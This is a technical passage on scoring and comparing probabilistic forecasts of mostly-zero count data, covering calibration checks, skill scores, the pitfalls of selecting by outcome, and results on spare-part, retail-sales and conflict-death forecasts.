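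An infinite penalty is harder to justify when it results from how the forecaster computed her probabilities. Suppose she draws 1,000 random counts from the correct Poisson distribution and uses their frequencies as her forecast. There is about a 49% chance that no draw equals 4. If customers then buy four units, her logarithmic score is infinite although her model was right. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, suggest smoothing the simulated frequencies, or averaging the probabilities the model computes during the simulation instead of counting draws. Climatology based on the pump seal's first 20 weeks would also get an infinite logarithmic score in the first week with three sales, but its RPS for that week would be 2.6.

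The logarithmic score also does not depend on where the forecast put the rest of its probability. Suppose four units sell, and two forecasts each gave that outcome a 10% chance. The first put the remaining 90% on three units, and the second put it on zero. Both have a logarithmic score of 2.30, but the RPS is 0.81 for the first and 3.24 for the second.

Statisticians disagree about whether a score should give credit for probability placed near the observed count. Gneiting and Raftery quote Bernardo's argument that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability assigned to what actually happened. Under mild conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score that depends on this probability alone. Atmospheric scientists have argued for giving credit to near misses. This is probably also the better approach for managing stock, since a store with three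 units is far better prepared for an order of four than a store with none.

But the RPS is not very sensitive to how much probability a forecast gives to rare large counts. When the observed count is 4, the Poisson forecast scores slightly better than the negative binomial, although it gives that count only a sixteenth as much probability. The negative binomial scores worse because it puts more probability on zero, the count furthest below 4.

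If demand is negative binomial, weeks with more than three sales make up 2.6% of all weeks. They account for nearly three quarters of the negative binomial's average advantage under the logarithmic score but less than 2% of its advantage under the RPS, which comes mainly from predicting the zeros better. An analyst who cares about large orders could therefore choose the right distribution by RPS without having tested how well it predicts them.

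Quantile scores are useful when the decision is known. If a leftover unit costs $1 and a missing unit $99, the storekeeper's cost for the week is the 99% quantile score multiplied by $100. The quantile scores of 0.069 and 0.129 in the table above correspond to the last section's expected costs of $6.93 and $12.85 for the part with negative binomial demand. At the 95% level, both forecasts have a quantile of 2, so they always score the same. The CRPS is twice the average of the quantile scores over all levels, so the few levels where the tail matters have little influence on it.

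For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score weights users equally whatever their cost ratio, while Gneiting and Raftery show that the logarithmic score weights a ratio c by 1/(c(1 − c)). This gives a user with a ratio of 1% about 25 times the weight of a user with a ratio of 50%, so the logarithmic score may be better for warnings of rare, costly events. Gneiting and Raftery also note that an analyst can give more weight to the important terms of the CRPS, such as those for large counts, without making it improper.

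Proper scores can differ in how they rank the same real forecasts. Held and Meyer compared forecasts of weekly flu cases in Switzerland up to 30 weeks ahead. A negative binomial model built for epidemics had a worse logarithmic score than a general-purpose time series model (9.25 against 8.88), but a better Dawid-Sebastiani score, which is a proper score that uses only the mean and variance of each forecast. They recommend reporting several scores.

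The analyst must also decide which quantity to score. If demand in one month depends on demand in the month before, good monthly forecasts don't guarantee a good forecast of total demand over several months, so Snyder and colleagues scored both.

### Checking calibration

Gneiting and colleagues say density forecasts should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match the frequencies later observed, and they are sharper when their distributions are more concentrated. A forecast that assigns probability one to zero sales every week is as sharp as possible, but it is not calibrated if any sales occur.

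Proper scores reward both qualities, but a poor average score does not tell the forecaster what to fix. Calibration checks can.

The usual check outside count data is the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast's cumulative probability at the observed value. If the temperature turns out to be 12 degrees and the forecast gave a 30% chance of 12 degrees or less, the PIT is 0.30. When the forecasts are right, the PIT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a histogram of many PIT values is flat.

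Checking for a flat histogram of the probability integral transform (PIT) fails for counts, as Kolassa explains, because the PIT can take only a few values. Even a correct Poisson forecast gives a histogram with a few spikes and large gaps. If its mean is 0.4, the PIT is 0.670 in every week without a sale and 0.938 in every week with one sale.

One repair is to pick a random point in the gap below the PIT value:

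u = P_(y−1) + v × (P_y − P_(y−1))

Here v is a random number between 0 and 1, and P_(−1) is 0. If one unit sells and v is 0.25, then u = 0.670 + 0.25 × 0.268 = 0.737. Randomizing makes the histogram flat for a correct forecast, because 67% of weeks have no sale and their values of u spread evenly from 0 to 0.67. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* uses this randomized PIT for Ebola case counts in Sierra Leone. The drawback of randomizing is that new random numbers give a different histogram, which can matter in a short record.

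Czado, Gneiting and Held proposed a version without random numbers in 2009, and Paul and Meyer document software for it in *pit {surveillance}*. The analyst spreads each observation evenly over its whole gap instead of choosing one point. For example, a week with one sale covers the range from 0.670 to 0.938. In a histogram with ten bars, 0.1/0.268, or 37%, of that week goes to the bar from 0.7 to 0.8, and another 37% goes to the bar from 0.8 to 0.9. The bar below these two gets 11%, and the bar above them gets 14%.

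*Association between respiratory hospital admissions and air quality in Portugal* interprets a U-shaped histogram as a sign that the forecast distributions are too narrow, and an upside-down U as a sign that they are too wide. These shapes can be hard to recognize when most of the series is zeros. For example, if demand is negative binomial and the forecast is Poisson, each of the first six bars contains 12.0% of the observations, and the last four contain 9.6%, 4.0%, 4.0% and 10.6%. Only the right half of the U is visible, even though the forecast is far too narrow.

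The left side is flat because every week without a sale covers the whole range from 0 to 0.670. The first six bars are therefore always equal, and their height depends only on how often nothing sold. For the pump seal, the flat stretch covers at least 74% of the histogram.

Interval coverage is also awkward to check. The central 90% interval of the Poisson forecast runs from 0 to 2 and should contain 99% of the counts. It cannot end at 1, because the forecast gives counts above 1 a probability of 6.2%, and a central 90% interval can leave out at most 5% at each end. Coverage above 90% is therefore not evidence that the forecast is too wide.

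### Checking the zeros and the chance of an event

A simpler check is to add up p₀, the forecast probability of a zero in each period, and compare the total with the number of zeros observed. If the counts are independent given the forecasts, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of p₀(1 − p₀) over all periods.

The Poisson forecast predicts that 67 of 100 weeks will have no sales, with a standard error of 4.7. If demand is negative binomial, about 80 weeks will have no sales, which is 2.8 standard errors more than the Poisson forecast.

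The same comparison works for every other count. topmodels' *graphical evaluation methodology* recommends a rootogram for this, a chart of observed and expected frequencies. Over 1,000 weeks of negative binomial demand, the Poisson forecast would show these errors:

| Units sold in a week | Weeks expected under the Poisson forecast | Weeks observed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 670 | 803 |
| 1 | 268 | 107 |
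| 2 | 54 | 43 |
| 3 or more | 8 | 47 |

The predicted total number of zeros can be right even if the forecasts for individual weeks are wrong. Suppose someone shuffles the pump seal's maintenance schedule, so that the forecasts for quiet and busy weeks fall on random dates. The forecasts still predict no sale in 91% of weeks, which matches the observed share.

A reliability diagram exposes this error. The analyst groups the weeks by their forecast chance of at least one sale and plots how often a sale occurred in each group. Points for calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. With the correct schedule, the forecasts for the two groups are 4.9% and 25.9%, and the observed frequencies match them. With the shuffled schedule, sales occur in 9.1% of weeks in both groups, so the point for the 4.9% forecast is above the diagonal and the point for the 25.9% forecast is below it. If the forecaster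 doubles both rates in the correct schedule, the forecasts rise to 9.5% and 45.1% while the observed frequencies remain 4.9% and 25.9%, so both points are below the diagonal.

Groups with few weeks make the diagram unreliable. If a year has ten busy weeks and the true chance of a sale in each is 26%, there is a one in four chance that at least four of them have a sale, which would put the observed frequency at 40% or more. The topmodels documentation suggests putting equal numbers of forecasts in each group but notes that the result can still be unstable.

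A diagram for "at least one sale" also doesn't show the size of orders. A forecaster worried about large orders needs a second diagram, such as one for "at least three sales", and much more data to fill it.

### Skill relative to climatology

An average RPS of 0.084 means little by itself, so analysts compare it with the score of climatology on the same periods. They can extend the earlier definition of skill from squared error to any score whose best possible value is zero:

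skill = 1 − (average score of the forecast / average score of climatology)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, climatology has a skill of 0, and a forecast worse than climatology has negative skill.

For the pump seal with the correct schedule, the expected RPS is 0.0844 and that of climatology is 0.0917, so the skill is 8%. Other scores give different figures for the same forecasts:

| Score | Skill of the forecasts that use the schedule |
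|---|---|
| RPS | 8% |
| Brier, zero or not | 9% |
| Logarithmic | 11% |
| 70% quantile | 0% |
| 90% quantile | 35% |
| 96% quantile | 0% |

The quantile scores differ because the schedule changes the best stock at 90% but not at 70% or 96%, as in the last section's stocking example.

A forecast can be calibrated and still have no skill. Gneiting and Raftery note that climatological forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness. For the pump seal, climatology gives a 9.1% chance of a sale in each week, and a sale occurs in 9.1% of weeks. The reliability diagram has a single point on the diagonal, and the skill is zero. The schedule has skill because it separates the weeks into two groups while keeping each group calibrated.

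Gneiting and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated observations of a continuous quantity. An ideal forecaster, who knew the current state of the system, and a climatological forecaster, who did not, both had flat PIT histograms. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals averaged 3.29 in width, compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster, and her CRPS was 0.56 compared with 0.78, a skill of 28%.

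A third forecaster in the simulation issued only wrong forecasts, which were randomly too high, too low or too wide. These errors nearly cancelled out, so its PIT histogram looked flat too. Its CRPS was 0.61, much better than climatology's, because its forecasts still followed the state of the system. A flat histogram therefore doesn't show that individual forecasts are right, and faulty forecasts can still have considerable skill.

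Larger errors can still eliminate the skill, as they did earlier under squared error. When the pump seal forecaster doubles both rates, her Brier skill falls from 9% to −2%.

Forecasts usually become less skillful at longer horizons. In Held and Meyer's flu data, the benchmark was a distribution fitted to the same calendar week in earlier years. One week ahead, the best models beat the benchmark, with a logarithmic score of 7.71 against 8.06. Up to 30 weeks ahead, the benchmark scored 8.86 and none of the four models tested did better than 8.88. Zeros don't explain this loss of skill, because the flu counts run into the thousands.

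Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, so a forecaster can sometimes raise her expected skill by misreporting. Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible for the Brier skill score as the number of independent forecasts grows. A forecaster whose pay depends on a short record should therefore be judged by her average score rather than her skill score.

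A difference in scores may also be due to chance. For independent forecasts, Held and Meyer suggest a paired t-test on the score differences, or a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two forecasters' scores to see how large a difference chance would produce. When forecasts are made several periods ahead, the periods they cover overlap, so successive errors are not independent. The Diebold-Mariano test allows for this dependence.

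## How a large share of zeros misleads comparisons between forecasts

Almost any forecaster can predict the quiet periods of an intermittent series, so these periods are of little use for comparing two forecasts. When they make up most of the record, the average scores can be almost equal even if one forecast is much better in the periods with events. Analysts sometimes respond by scoring only those periods, or by counting the periods in which each forecast scores better, but both methods can favor the worse forecast.

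### How zeros dilute a score

Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, used machine learning to forecast deaths in armed conflict for the VIEWS contest. Their map divides Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 cells of 0.5° latitude by 0.5° longitude, so a year has 157,320 grid-months. In the six years they tested, only about 1% of grid-months had any deaths (between 1,277 and 1,683 a year). In the other 99%, a forecast that is certain of zero has a perfect CRPS of 0.

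Suppose two forecasts have average scores of 2.0 and 1.9 over 1,000 grid-months in a war zone. An analyst then adds 99,000 grid-months from peaceful places, where both forecasts assign probability 1 to zero deaths and nobody dies. The averages fall to 0.020 and 0.019, and their difference falls from 0.1 to 0.001.

The better forecast is as useful as before, and its skill relative to the other is still 5%. The standard error of the difference also falls to about a hundredth of its earlier value, so the evidence that one forecast is better has not changed. A difference in the third decimal place is therefore no reason to dismiss a forecast.

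Average scores also depend heavily on how much violence there was. Across the six years, the correlation between the main model's yearly CRPS and the number of deaths was above 0.9999, so a worse score in a year with more deaths is almost no evidence that the forecasts got worse.

### What a lead of 0.007 is worth

The best forecasts by Mittermaier and colleagues beat the best benchmark by an average of 0.007 in CRPS. To find out whether such a small lead matters, they simulated data with the same number of grid-months and the same share of zeros as each real year. They drew the positive counts from a smoothed distribution of past counts below 1,000. Their "perfect" forecast for each grid-month was 1,000 draws from a Poisson distribution whose mean was the simulated count.

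They then made these forecasts worse in two ways. To lower accuracy, they took some of the forecasts for grid-months with deaths and swapped them with all-zero forecasts from elsewhere. At 80% accuracy in the 2018 setting, for example, 255 of the 1,277 forecasts of violence are in the wrong place. To add noise, they randomly shifted the forecasts' centers by up to 50 deaths in either direction.

Without noise, the CRPS in the 2018 setting rose from 0.007 for perfect forecasts to 0.172 at 10% accuracy, or about 0.018 for every 10 percentage points of accuracy lost. In the 2023 setting, which had the most grid-months with deaths, it rose by about 0.027 for every 10 points. With the most noise, the increases were less than half as large.

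On the 2018 scale, a lead of 0.007 corresponds to about four percentage points of accuracy, or moving about 50 of the 1,277 forecasts to the right place. That could be a useful improvement. But the simulation only converts a difference in score into a difference in accuracy. It doesn't estimate how large a lead could arise by chance, so it doesn't justify Mittermaier and colleagues' conclusion that the lead is a real improvement rather than random variation.

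The accuracy scale is also artificial, because no real forecaster can center a forecast on the outcome itself. Each swap is penalized twice, once for the deaths it misses and once for the false alarm. As a result, forecasting zero with certainty everywhere would score about as well as a forecast with 50% accuracy.

The simulation also does not include the largest counts, and the real scores for 2021 and 2022 fall outside its range. An average lead of 0.007 over 157,320 grid-months adds up to about 1,100 deaths, so a forecast could gain a whole year's lead in a single grid-month by coming that much closer to the truth.

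The yearly results are better evidence, because the lead was positive in all six years and ranged from 0.004 to 0.014. If the years were independent, the standard error of the average lead would be about 0.0016, which would make chance an unlikely explanation. But many wars last for years, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### Why scoring only the events rewards false alarms

An analyst who finds that zeros hide the differences between forecasters may want to leave the zeros out. Consider again the part with negative binomial demand, which sells 0.4 units a week on average and more than three in 2.6% of weeks. Suppose one forecaster gives the correct distribution every week, a second, the alarmist, always forecasts Poisson sales with a mean of 5, and a third is always certain that nothing will sell. The table gives their expected RPS.

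| Forecast | All weeks | Only weeks with more than three sales | All weeks, threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution | 0.35 | 4.76 | 0.064 |
| Alarmist | 3.44 | 1.03 | 1.079 |
| Certain zero | 0.40 | 5.46 | 0.065 |

The alarmist scores much better than the correct forecast if the analyst counts only the weeks with more than three sales. Over all weeks, the alarmist's score is about ten times as bad as that of the correct forecast.

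*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) explains why this happens. When an analyst multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report becomes the true distribution with each probability multiplied by that outcome's weight and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If only weeks with more than three sales count, the forecaster scores best by claiming every week that sales are certain to exceed three. Under squared error, her best point forecast would be 5.46, the average in such weeks, instead of 0.4.

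Lerch and colleagues also simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. The extremist's CRPS was much worse over all cases (2.05 compared with 0.46) but better on the highest 5% of outcomes (0.79 compared with 0.96). When the outcomes were highly predictable, the perfect forecaster scored better on the extreme cases too, but mostly-zero series are rarely that predictable.

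This kind of selection can produce absurd results in real data. When Lerch and colleagues evaluated four models of US inflation on only the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, all four seemed to predict better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter.

### Selecting by forecast and weighting by threshold

An analyst can safely select periods by the forecast, as in the earlier method of sorting forecasts into buckets, or by anything else the forecasters knew beforehand, such as whether there was fighting in the previous year. A forecast that uses this information correctly still has the best expected score in the selected periods, because the selection did not depend on what happened next.

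Another remedy is a threshold-weighted score, which uses all periods but emphasizes large counts. To focus on sales above three, the analyst drops the first three terms of the RPS and starts the sum at "three or fewer". The last column of the table shows that the alarmist then loses badly, because the score again penalizes false alarms.

However, the threshold-weighted score hardly separates the correct distribution from a forecast of certain zero. A 20-week record has a 58% chance of containing no week with more than three sales. In such a record, the zero forecast gets a perfect weighted score and beats the correct forecast. Lerch and colleagues found the same problem with 100 simulated observations from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, tests based on the weighted scores more often favored a forecast with too light a tail. In general, these tests were no better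 at finding the right forecast than tests based on ordinary scores.

Some other weighted scores can't be computed in such cases. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), which describes software for these scores, warns that an outcome-weighted score is undefined if neither the outcome nor any simulated draw exceeds the threshold.

The choice of score has also affected a debate about weather forecasts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a physics-based model with three AI models on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model generally had the smallest error on the records that occurred, but under a threshold-weighted squared error it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

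The physics-based model missed 47% of heat records, while an AI model called Aurora missed 73%. But 65% of the heat records that the physics-based model forecast did not occur, compared with 29% for Aurora. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration. The weighted error penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, so a user who fears misses more than false alarms could reasonably disagree with the weighted ranking.

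### Ranking conflict forecasts by country

Mittermaier and colleagues also ranked their main model and five benchmarks by CRPS in each of 80 countries. The main model's average rank was 3.70, the fifth best of the six. When they kept only the countries that had deaths in the test year, its average rank was 2.43, the best of the six. They consider these countries the most relevant and conclude that the model's advantage comes from places with violence.

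The two rankings are biased in opposite directions. In every year, at least 39 of the 80 countries had no deaths. The model always assigns a small probability to violence, while the benchmarks generally forecast zero with certainty for a country with no past violence. If that country stays peaceful, the benchmarks tie for first place and the model comes last, even if its penalty is tiny.

Keeping only countries with deaths selects them by outcome, so the model's false alarms in peaceful countries no longer count. This bias is milder than in the spare-part example because the peaceful cells and months in the remaining countries still count. A fairer ranking would use only countries that had violence in the years before the forecast.

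Their conclusion about the source of the advantage can be reached without a ranking, at least in comparison with the all-zero benchmark. That benchmark forecasts zero with certainty, so its CRPS is perfect wherever nobody dies, and no model can beat it there. Any overall lead over it must come from places where people died.

### When most series pick the wrong forecast

Ranks can mislead even when nobody selects by outcome. In *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) drew 100,000 test sets from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On each set, they compared the scores of the true distribution and a narrower one with a standard deviation of 0.85. The table shows how often the true distribution had the better score.

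| Values in each test set | CRPS | 90% quantile score | 99% quantile score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 41% | 9% |
| 28 | 69% | 62% | 42% |
| 100 | 84% | 71% | 63% |

With four values in each test set, the narrow distribution scored better than the true distribution in 91% of the comparisons at the 99% quantile. Yet the true distribution had the better average score for every measure and every test length.

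Because scores are skewed, a forecast that is too narrow can score better than the true distribution in most test sets. The true 99% quantile is 2.33, and the narrow distribution puts it at 1.98. When every value in a test set is below 1.98, the narrow forecast scores better because its quantile exceeds those values by less. This happens in 91% of test sets of four values. In the other sets, the narrow forecast usually loses by far more than it gains in these. The average score reflects the size of these losses, but a rank or a win rate does not.

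The same thing happens with the spare part whose demand is negative binomial. Its correct 99% quantile is 5, and a Poisson forecast with the same mean gives 2. The Poisson forecast wins whenever no week in the test has more than two sales, which happens in 82% of four-week tests and 26% of 28-week tests. Testing more parts doesn't help, because with 10,000 such parts and four weeks of data for each, the Poisson forecast would still win on about 8,200 of them.

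Corani and colleagues then compared Poisson and negative binomial forecasts on 30,490 series of daily sales from the M5 competition, with test periods of up to 28 days. By both average rank and average score, the negative binomial did better on CRPS and the Poisson did better at the 75% and 83.5% quantiles. At the 97.5% quantile, the negative binomial had the better average score at every test length, but the better average rank only in longer tests. At the 99.5% quantile, the Poisson still had the better average rank in 28-day tests.

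Nobody knows the true distribution of these sales, so the real data alone can't prove the ranks wrong. Corani and colleagues assume that the negative binomial is the better choice, partly because the ranks moved towards it as the tests got longer. Their simulation, where the true distribution is known, makes this assumption convincing.

The median score and the average ratio of a forecast's score to a benchmark's can fail in the same way. In the simulated sets of four, the average ratio at the 99% quantile made the narrow distribution look about 7% better than the true one. This is a reason to be wary of averaging skill scores over many short series.

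### Putting series on a common scale

Average scores are more reliable than ranks, but a few large series can dominate the average. Even with the correct forecast, the expected RPS is 0.29 for a part with Poisson sales averaging 0.4 a week and 3.57 for a part averaging 40. Improving the RPS by 1% on the fast-moving part would therefore lower the total more than improving it by 10% on the slow one.

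In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, Bolin and Wallin (2019) modeled the number of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Leaving out about 20 of the busiest segments halved the average CRPS.

Analysts usually deal with this by dividing each series' score by a measure of its scale, but the choice of divisor can change which series matter most. Dividing by average sales would give 0.72 for the slow part and 0.09 for the fast one, so the slow part would now dominate. Dividing by climatology's score on past data would give about 1 for both.

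Corani and colleagues tried both of these divisors and a third, the average change from one period to the next, which MASE also uses. They warn that the third may give the most intermittent series too much influence, but in their tests all three led to the same choice between the Poisson and the negative binomial. None works for a part that has never sold, because the divisor is then zero.

Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS that adjusts for the uncertainty in each forecast and is still proper. In the form where lower is better, it is

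scaled CRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|

where y is the outcome, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E means the expected value. Dividing by E|X − X′| reduces the penalty for a large miss if the forecast was very uncertain. The logarithm penalizes forecasters who exaggerate their uncertainty to take advantage of this.

This score is undefined for a forecast with no spread, because the formula then divides by zero. On a mostly-zero series, a forecaster who draws simulated counts will often get only zeros, and so a forecast with no spread.

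Scaling is also not always desirable. Bolin and Wallin point out that scaling the scores for county disease counts would give people in small counties more weight than people in large ones. Similarly, if every death in a conflict should count equally, the unscaled CRPS is the natural choice, although a single month with very many deaths can then dominate it.

### How many events a comparison needs

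A long record may still contain too few events to tell two forecasts apart. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, considered a map with 10,000 cells. One forecast gives every cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, which amounts to about 10 cells with earthquakes. Another gives every cell a third of that chance, or about 3 cells with earthquakes.

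The difference between the two average scores depends only on how many cells have an earthquake, so the 10,000 observations contribute only a single count to the comparison. Serafini and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for the expected difference and choose a forecast only if the interval excludes zero. Under the logarithmic score, they choose the higher forecast if at least 12 cells have earthquakes and the lower if at most one does.

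If the higher forecast is right, an experiment has only a 30% chance of favoring it under the logarithmic score, or 21% under the Brier score. If the lower forecast is right, the chance is 15% under either score. Experiments would almost never favor the wrong forecast, but most would be inconclusive, even though one forecast is three times the other. By the same method, an experiment needs about 40 expected events for an 80% chance of favoring the higher forecast under the logarithmic score when that forecast is right. Serafini and colleagues recommend doing this kind of calculation before looking at the data.

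Adding zeros to a sample doesn't make up for having few events. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) reports simulated tests of whether two variables are related. When the number of events was held fixed, the ordinary correlation test detected a real relationship only 50–60% of the time, no matter how many cases without events the sample contained. Every test in the study detected the relationship every time when there were 500 events.

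A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average scores when the true difference is about 2.8 times its standard error. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* uses this rule to work out which differences can be detected in 144 weeks of data. For the pump seal, detecting the maintenance schedule's gain over climatology this reliably would take about 490 weeks, only about 45 of them with a sale.

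These calculations assume that events are independent, but an earthquake sets off aftershocks, and a war can cause deaths in many neighboring cells for months. The 1,277 grid-months with deaths in 2018 therefore contain much less information than 1,277 unrelated events would. For this reason, Serafini and colleagues suggest the Diebold-Mariano test.

With tens of thousands of series, the problem is the opposite. Corani and colleagues note that the Diebold-Mariano test then tends to find even tiny differences significant, and they suggest deciding in advance which differences are too small to matter. A storekeeper could set that threshold in dollars. At the earlier costs of $1 for a leftover unit and $99 for a missing one, a difference of 0.001 in the 99% quantile score is worth ten cents a week for each part.

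## What tests on demand and conflict data found

Nobody knows the true distribution behind a real series, so researchers can only compare forecasts with one another and with simple benchmarks. The main tests on spare parts, shop sales and deaths in armed conflict scored point forecasts by squared or absolute error, and distributions by quantile scores, CRPS and similar measures. None measured the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, although their squared errors give some idea of how low it would have been.

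Older studies by Snyder and colleagues on car parts and by Kolassa on daily sales from two retailers found the Poisson distribution too narrow for real demand. They also used proper scores rather than correlation.

### Eleven methods on 5,000 Royal Air Force parts

Damato, Zambon and colleagues compared eleven methods on four data sets. The most intermittent is the Royal Air Force set from earlier sections, which has seven years of monthly demand for 5,000 parts. Each method forecast the last two years, one year at a time. They scored the forecast mean by its root mean squared error and five quantiles by the quantile score, then divided each score by a measure of the part's usual month-to-month change in demand.

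| Method | Mean | Median | 97.5% quantile | 99.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Tweedie (TWEES) | 0.702 | 0.316 | 0.406 | 0.221 |
| Smoothed hurdle Poisson (HSPES) | 0.703 | 0.316 | 0.396 | 0.241 |
| Past frequencies (EMPSD) | 0.703 | 0.316 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
| Fitted fixed distribution (PARAMSD) | 0.703 | 0.316 | 0.398 | 0.221 |
| Normal with a Markov chain (MARWAL) | 0.703 | 0.536 | 0.429 | 0.309 |
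| Smoothed negative binomial (NEGBINES) | 0.704 | 0.316 | 0.407 | 0.215 |
| Bayesian negative binomial (BETANBB) | 0.709 | 0.316 | 0.417 | 0.225 |
| Normal with a positive mean (NNARMA) | 0.715 | 0.549 | 0.429 | 0.309 |
| Bayesian Poisson (GAMPOISB) | 0.720 | 0.383 | 0.472 | 0.375 |
| Resampled order sizes (WSS) | 0.722 | 0.316 | 0.415 | 0.209 |
| Resampled sizes and intervals (VZ) | 0.741 | 0.317 | 0.492 | 0.364 |

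For forecasts of the mean, the worst method scores 6% worse than the best. Seven of the eleven methods have the same score for the median, almost certainly because they forecast a median of zero for nearly every part. At the 99.5% quantile, the worst score is 79% higher than the best.

The WSS method ranks tenth on the mean but first at the 99.5% quantile, so a planner who chose by squared error would reject it. WSS makes the chance of demand in one month depend on whether there was demand the month before, and it takes order sizes from past orders with some random variation added.

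MARWAL ties for second in forecasting the mean, but its score for the median is 70% worse than that of most other methods, and its score for the 99.5% quantile is 48% worse than the best. It models demand with a normal distribution, whose median equals its mean. It therefore forecasts a positive median for parts where zero would be right, and its upper tail is too thin for occasional large orders.

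The large differences at the 99.5% quantile are probably not due to chance. The test covers 120,000 part-months, and demand should exceed a correct 99.5% quantile in up to 600 of them. That many cases are enough to distinguish 0.209 from 0.375, but perhaps not 0.209 from 0.215.

The squared errors suggest that the forecasts correlated very weakly with demand over time. Past frequencies give the same mean for every month of a test year, so they contain no information about timing within the year. Their error was 0.703, and the best smoothing method lowered it to 0.702, which reduces the squared error by about 0.3%. By Murphy's formula, a calibrated forecast with that much skill has a correlation of only about 0.05 with demand, though this conversion is rough because the scores are rounded averages over thousands of parts. A manager who checked each part's forecasts by correlation would probably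 have dismissed all eleven methods, including those that forecast large orders well.

### When past frequencies are enough

Forecasts based on past frequencies, which earlier sections called climatology, were hard to beat on some data sets and poor on others. The table shows how much worse they scored than the best of the eleven methods.

| Data set | Zeros | History available | Mean | 75% quantile | 99.5% quantile |
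|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts (Auto) | 22% | 12–18 months | 0% | 1% | 144% |
| Pasta products | 24% | about 1,750 days | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| Royal Air Force parts | 90% | 60–72 months | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Walmart products (TinyM5) | 51% | about 1,870 days | 8% | 20% | 10% |

With just 12 months of data on the car parts, past frequencies can only put the highest quantile at or near the largest count so far. PARAMSD, which fits the best of five standard distributions, can put it higher, and this nearly halved the score at that quantile, from 0.100 to 0.052. Fitting a distribution made hardly any difference at the 99.5% quantile on the two daily data sets, which each have almost five years of history or more.

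The Walmart products are the only data set where methods that update their forecasts were clearly best on the mean and the middle quantiles, probably because sales of these products drift over the years, which makes a five-year average out of date. Even there, past frequencies had the second-best 99.5% quantile score of the eleven methods. On the pasta products, which are also daily retail sales, past frequencies stayed close to the best method throughout.

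The best updating method on the Walmart products was TWEES, at least for the mean. Its squared error was about 15% below that of past frequencies, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.4 by the same rough conversion. After each period, TWEES updates its estimate of expected demand:

new mean = α × latest count + θ × long-run average + (1 − α − θ) × old mean

The method updates its estimate of the chance of any demand in the same way, counting a period with demand as 1 and a period without as 0. It then sets the spread of a Tweedie distribution so that the distribution's chance of nonzero demand matches this estimate.

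The term with θ pulls the forecast back towards the long-run average. Suppose the pump seal's forecast and long-run average are both 0.2, and α and θ are both 0.1. After eight weeks without a sale, the forecast is 0.117, compared with 0.086 under ordinary exponential smoothing. It won't drop below 0.1, however long the quiet spell lasts. This keeps the forecast from falling too far when a quiet spell is only chance, but leaves it too high for a part that has stopped selling.

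An adjustment that improves the mean forecast can make the tail forecast worse. Damato, Zambon and colleagues adjusted the pasta forecasts to make those for products, brands and total sales consistent with one another. The best adjustment for the mean forecast lowered its error from 0.741 to 0.733 but raised the 99.5% quantile score from 0.052 to 0.057.

### One model per series or one for all

All eleven methods are local, meaning each is fitted to one series at a time. A global model is fitted to all the series in a data set together, which might help when each has few sales. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues compared the two approaches on five data sets with 42,174 series in total, again without measuring correlation. Most of the series come from M5, a 2020 competition to forecast Walmart's daily sales.

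The best global model was TiDE, a fairly small neural network that forecasts the distributions for all future periods at once. Global models generally beat local ones at the 80%, 90% and 95% quantiles, but at the 99% quantile the best local model was about as good. Larger networks took longer to train, and their accuracy was lower or varied more between training runs.

The Royal Air Force parts were again an exception, with past frequencies giving the best forecasts of the mean and the 80% and 90% quantiles. Each part had so few orders that even a network trained on all 5,000 parts did no better.

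The researchers also tested the TiDE network with different families of distributions. Replacing the negative binomial with the Tweedie changed the median's score by at most 0.02 on any data set, but improved the 99% quantile's score on all five, by between 0.13 and 0.97. Scores are scaled so that forecasts based on past frequencies score 1 on the data those frequencies came from.

On the same scale, past frequencies were less reliable in the tail than at the median. For the Royal Air Force parts, their median scored as well on new data as on old, but the score of their 99% quantile was 2.12 times as high on the new data. For the car parts, where each series had only 18 months of history, the 99% quantile's score was 4.16 times as high. This quantile fits past data well because it is at or near the highest count on record, but the next large order may be bigger.

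Boosted trees did well in M5's contest for point forecasts. These models add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues tested a version that produces full distributions and found it slow and less accurate than the small networks. Its results also varied widely between training runs, so they left it out of the final comparison.

This doesn't show that boosted trees are unsuited to forecasting distributions, because the researchers could not rescale the series for the trees as they did for the networks, and the trees failed numerically on the M5 data when combined with a Tweedie distribution. Lainder and Wolfinger won M5's separate contest for quantile forecasts with boosted trees. But that contest scored totals for departments and stores as well as single products, so the win is only weak evidence about slow-moving items.

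### Why the VIEWS contest asked for distributions

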